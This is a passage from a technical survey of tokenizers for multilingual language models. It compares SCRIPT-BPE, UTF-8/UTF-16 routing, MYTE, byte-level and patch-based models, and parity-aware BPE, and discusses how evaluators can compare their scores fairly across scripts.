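Some researchers have kept BPE but changed the units it starts from, so that a Hindi letter needs one merge instead of two to become a single token:

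| Starting units for one character | English letter | Cyrillic letter | Hindi letter | Most emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 bytes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| SCRIPT | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| UTF-8/UTF-16 routing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

*BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (Land and Arnett, 2025) introduces SCRIPT, an encoding that represents each character with two units. The first identifies a group of characters, such as Devanagari letters and marks, and the second gives the character's place in that group. SCRIPT-BPE has to join a character's two units before it can merge that character with its neighbours, so no token can combine part of one character with part of the next.

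Without this restriction, tokens that mix whole and partial characters can be very common. When Land and Arnett trained an ordinary byte-level tokenizer on Thai, 42,831 of its roughly 64,000 entries were mixed in this way, because a few early merges across character boundaries led to many more. Applying the same restriction to ordinary bytes reduced the average number of mixed tokens across twelve languages from 5,193 to 183, and text took slightly fewer tokens than before.

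For large languages, the new starting units themselves made almost no difference to token counts. These are tokens per character after 256,000 merges on multilingual text:

| Starting units | Rule for cutting text before merging | Hindi | Thai | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | GPT-4's | 0.506 | 0.426 | 0.215 |
| Bytes | GPT-4o's | 0.325 | 0.316 | 0.215 |
| SCRIPT | GPT-4o's | 0.325 | 0.316 | 0.215 |

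GPT-4's pre-tokenization rule splits Hindi and Thai words at vowel signs and other marks, and replacing it reduced the number of tokens by more than a quarter in both languages. Replacing bytes as the starting units made almost no difference to the token count, presumably because 256,000 merges are enough to build the common letters of a widely used language from any units.

Starting units matter more when a script gets few merges. Kim and Jung keep characters that take one or two bytes in UTF-8 and switch longer ones to UTF-16, another Unicode encoding, which stores most of them in two bytes. The letter अ changes from E0 A4 85 to 05 09, so joining its bytes into one token takes one merge instead of two. The two encodings use separate sets of 256 symbols, so the decoder can tell which encoding each symbol comes from.

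In tokenizers with 32,000 entries trained on text in 101 languages, routing reduced Santali from 341 to 223 tokens per sentence and Tibetan from 337 to 287, while English stayed at 31. The Gini coefficient fell by 9%, but by only 2% with 256,000 entries, because larger vocabularies leave less for routing to improve.

Even after a reduction of a third, Santali takes more than seven times as many tokens as English. None of the 101 training languages mainly uses Santali's script, so the tokenizer had little chance to learn longer pieces. Routing makes a token limit less unfair to Santali, but an evaluator would still need a content-matched limit.

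MYTE, which Limisiewicz and colleagues introduced in 2024, departs further from UTF-8 by giving codes to morphemes instead of characters. According to Lee and colleagues, software finds 4,096 morphemes in each language, and each gets a short sequence of bytes. In the original tests, MYTE shortened text in all 99 languages, by about 1% in Chinese and nearly 70% in Burmese. The language with the longest text took 1.7 times as many bytes as English, compared with 3.5 times in UTF-8.

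However, MYTE's sequences are long in every language. Kim and Jung measured 109 codes for an average English sentence, compared with 31 tokens for their BPE tokenizer. A 512-token output cap that is ample for a BPE model could cut off many answers from a MYTE model, in English as well as Burmese.

### Five tokenizers at 182 million parameters

Kim and Jung compared these schemes by training one model with 182 million parameters for each of five tokenizers. Each model had a vocabulary of 32,000 entries and was trained on the same amount of text, measured in UTF-8 bytes. Kim and Jung applied BPE to MYTE's codes before training because using the codes directly would have required 2.6 times as many training steps.

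| Tokenizer | Bits per byte | Multilingual accuracy | English accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRIPT-BPE | 1.540 | 36.4% | 32.9% |
| UTF-16 only | 1.556 | 36.3% | 32.5% |
| UTF-8/UTF-16 routing | 1.564 | 36.8% | 33.0% |
| Ordinary byte-level BPE | 1.591 | 36.6% | 32.7% |
| MYTE with BPE | 1.647 | 36.5% | 32.2% |

The multilingual column averages three benchmarks on which random guessing would score about 33%, 50% and 25%, or 36.1% on average. All five models score within a point of that average, so their order means little. Kim and Jung also trained each model only once.

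Kim and Jung also report a Gini coefficient of bits per byte across languages, which was lowest for routing (0.194, against 0.201 for ordinary BPE). This is a doubtful measure of fairness, because equally good predictions give different bits per byte in different scripts. In an earlier comparison of just these two tokenizers, the advantage disappeared when they averaged over three training runs.

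### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary, so it avoids the bias towards certain languages that a tokenizer's training text can introduce. However, text in some languages still takes many more bytes in UTF-8 than the same text in others. In Kim and Jung's counts on FLORES, an average sentence takes 460 bytes in Burmese, 434 in Tibetan and 119 in simplified Chinese. Burmese sentences are thus 3.9 times as long as Chinese ones, and Tibetan sentences 3.6 times, slightly less than the factor of over four that Petrov and colleagues reported.

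Routing text between UTF-8 and UTF-16 helps byte-level models more than it helps BPE, because byte-level models have no merges to combine the bytes of long codes into fewer tokens. It shortens text by 29% to 33% in the 39 FLORES languages that mostly use three-byte characters. Burmese falls from 3.5 to 2.4 times the length of English, but it remains 3.8 times as long as Chinese because Chinese shrinks by the same proportion.

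Using bytes as a model's input units makes some distortions easier to predict but doesn't remove them. Every Hindi letter, common or rare, takes three tokens, so an evaluator can calculate a text's length without the model. Scoring options per token becomes the same as scoring them per byte, which favours Devanagari over Latin options in a mixed list. Averaging confidence over tokens still inflates it for any letter whose later bytes are easy to guess. Because the model writes each letter outside the basic Latin alphabet as several bytes, any output cap can stop it partway through a letter.

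There is some evidence that byte-level models predict text well in small languages. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) ranked several models by bits per byte in each of 200 languages. The purely byte-level model had the best average rank and the model with an ordinary tokenizer did poorly, though average ranks do not show how large the differences were. This is a fair use of bits per byte because it compares models on the same text and only within each language.

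### Grouping bytes into patches

Long sequences make byte-level models slow, so many recent designs group bytes into patches. A small network combines the bytes in each patch into one representation, a large network processes these representations, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. Most of the computation happens in the large network, so processing the same content takes more computation in a language that needs more patches.

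When a model groups bytes into patches, every text has a length in bytes and a length in patches, and limiting one does not set the same limit on the other. An evaluator has to find out which unit the software counts before setting a limit.

The designs differ in how they choose where a patch ends. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) of Pagnoni and colleagues starts a new patch where the next byte is hard for a small model to predict. This can disadvantage a language that the small model predicts poorly, because its text is split into more patches. In tests by Lee and colleagues, languages such as Burmese and Thai averaged 3.38 times as many patches as English.

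Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, instead converted existing models to work on bytes, using less than 1% of a typical training budget. During conversion, a boundary predictor learns to end patches where the original tokenizer ended its tokens, so the large network receives almost the same pieces as before, even though the converted model reads and writes bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues acknowledge that inefficiency outside English might persist because UTF-8 was designed mainly for the Latin script.

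*The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) examined this by script in Bwen-8B, which was converted from a Qwen3 model by the same method. The study chose 18 languages in which Qwen3's tokenizer splits an especially large share of characters. In each, the converted model kept at least 97% of the tokenizer's boundaries, including nearly all of those inside visible characters. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model with byte input treats scripts more equally than the model it came from.

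Developers could remove the harmful boundaries before conversion. Kim calculated that, for 17 languages written in Indian and Southeast Asian scripts, deleting only the boundaries inside visible characters would reduce the number of patches per code point from 6.1 times that of English to 2.25 times. These figures describe the boundaries that a predictor would learn to copy, and Kim did not convert a full model with them.

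UTF-8 also makes such boundaries hard to learn. Bolmo's predictor looks one byte ahead when it reads a prompt. After a Devanagari consonant, the next code point may be the vowel sign ि, which belongs to the same visible character, or the letter म, which starts a new one. Both begin with E0, so the predictor cannot distinguish them. Kim and Jung's routing gives them different first bytes, 3F and 2E. For small predictors that looked one symbol ahead, the average of the missed-boundary and false-boundary error rates was 8.76% with UTF-8 and 0.06% with routing. When Kim reversed the order of routing's two bytes, the error rate returned to 8.62%, so the improvement came from the byte order and not from the shorter text.

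### Four approaches on eleven languages

Lee and colleagues tested ordinary BPE, parity-aware BPE, MYTE and BLT under the same conditions. With each method, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 100 million sentences in English and ten languages used in Southeast Asia, including Chinese and Tamil. Tamil, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Thai are written in abugidas, scripts in which vowel signs attach to consonant letters.

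| | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium, Latin-script languages | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 2.36 |
| Premium, abugida languages | 2.18 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 3.38 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.220 | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.212 |
| Training time (hours) | 68 | 87 | 300 | 160 |
| Inference between sentences (chance 33.3%) | 40.6% | 40.4% | 42.5% | 36.3% |
| Cause and effect (chance 50%) | 61.0% | 58.7% | 54.9% | 53.3% |
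| Story completion (chance 50%) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 50.6% | 56.5% |
| Translation from English (BLEU, higher is better) | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.8 |

Parity-aware BPE nearly removed the difference between scripts. Under a 512-token cap, an answer in an abugida language can hold as much content as 235 English tokens with ordinary BPE and 420 with the parity-aware version.

The algorithm did not remove English's advantage. The other languages still averaged 1.24 times as many tokens as English, and the ratio was higher with larger vocabularies (1.15 with 45,000 entries and 1.25 with 135,000). The algorithm only helps the language that is compressed worst, so English can still end up with fewer tokens than the rest, perhaps through merges that it shares with other Latin-script languages. The Gini coefficient stays low because ten of the eleven languages have nearly equal token counts. An evaluator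 who compares each language with English still has to correct for the extra tokens.

Parity-aware BPE made token counts more equal across languages but scored slightly below ordinary BPE on all three multilingual tests and in translation. A shortage of training text may have limited every model in the smallest languages, since only about 10,000 of the 100 million sentences were in Lao.

MYTE did best at inference and translation but no better than chance at story completion. Lee and colleagues attribute its better results to its morphemes. Longer training could also have helped, since MYTE's longer sequences meant it took more than four times as long to train as ordinary BPE. But they report the same conclusions when every model trained on 38 billion tokens, even though the MYTE model then saw only about a seventh of the text. They suspect that BLT did poorly because its small model had too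 little text in the less common languages.

### Comparing a new tokenizer's scores with old ones

A developer who changes the tokenizer usually has to train a new model, and the old scores are not a reliable baseline for it. Suppose the old and new models predict a Hindi sentence equally well, at 120 bits in total, but the new tokenizer encodes it in 50 tokens instead of 100. Perplexity per token rises from 2.3 to 5.3, so the new model looks worse. A 512-token cap now fits twice as much Hindi, so accuracy may rise and make the new model look better.

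A new tokenizer can change the gap between two languages' scores even when text takes about as many tokens as before, so similar token counts do not make old and new scores comparable. Most tokenizers have two entries for common words, one with a space in front and one without. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, replaced the spaces with markers at word boundaries, so that each whole word needs only one entry. When they also marked punctuation and numbers, the number of characters per token changed by less than 1% on average. Yet small models trained with these BPE tokenizers improved by 0.005 bits per byte in English and 0.007 in Russian, with no significant change in Korean.

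The evaluator needs to rerun the old model alongside the new one, on the same text, with limits large enough for both. Published results from different experiments are a poor substitute. Kim and Jung's routing scored 1.530 bits per byte in one of their comparisons and 1.564 in another, where the tokenizer and the model were both trained on less text. That difference is larger than the gap between routing and ordinary BPE in either comparison.

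Bits per byte also requires a fixed divisor. Routing shortens Hindi from 333 bytes per sentence to 231. Dividing by the new length would raise bits per byte by 44% for the same predictions, so Kim and Jung always divide by the original UTF-8 length.

### When the tokenizer changes the text

Even with the right divisor, bits per byte compares models fairly only if each model has to predict the whole text. The total surprisal then corresponds to the number of bits needed to store the text and recover it exactly. Some of the new schemes alter the text first, so their total surprisal covers only the altered version.

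SCRIPT-BPE does not reproduce every input exactly, because it applies Unicode normalization (NFC) and removes certain characters, including those added in the latest version of Unicode. In Kim and Jung's tests, MYTE reproduced 154,023 of 155,063 characters but only 21,373 of the 37,671 strings in Unicode's normalization test. Their routing scheme reproduced every input.

The Hindi letter ड़ can be encoded as one code point or two. Suppose a text of 10,000 bytes contains it 100 times, with the form chosen at random each time. A model that has to reproduce the original text needs about one extra bit each time to predict the form, or about 100 bits in all. A model that reads normalized text doesn't need those bits, so it scores about 0.01 bits per byte better even if both models predict the letters equally well.

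Real text is usually more consistent than this, and Kim and Jung do not estimate how much the alterations affected their results. SCRIPT-BPE's lead over routing was 0.024 bits per byte, so its first place is uncertain. For a fairer comparison, an evaluator can normalize the test text before tokenizing it and exclude passages that at least one tokenizer cannot reproduce exactly.
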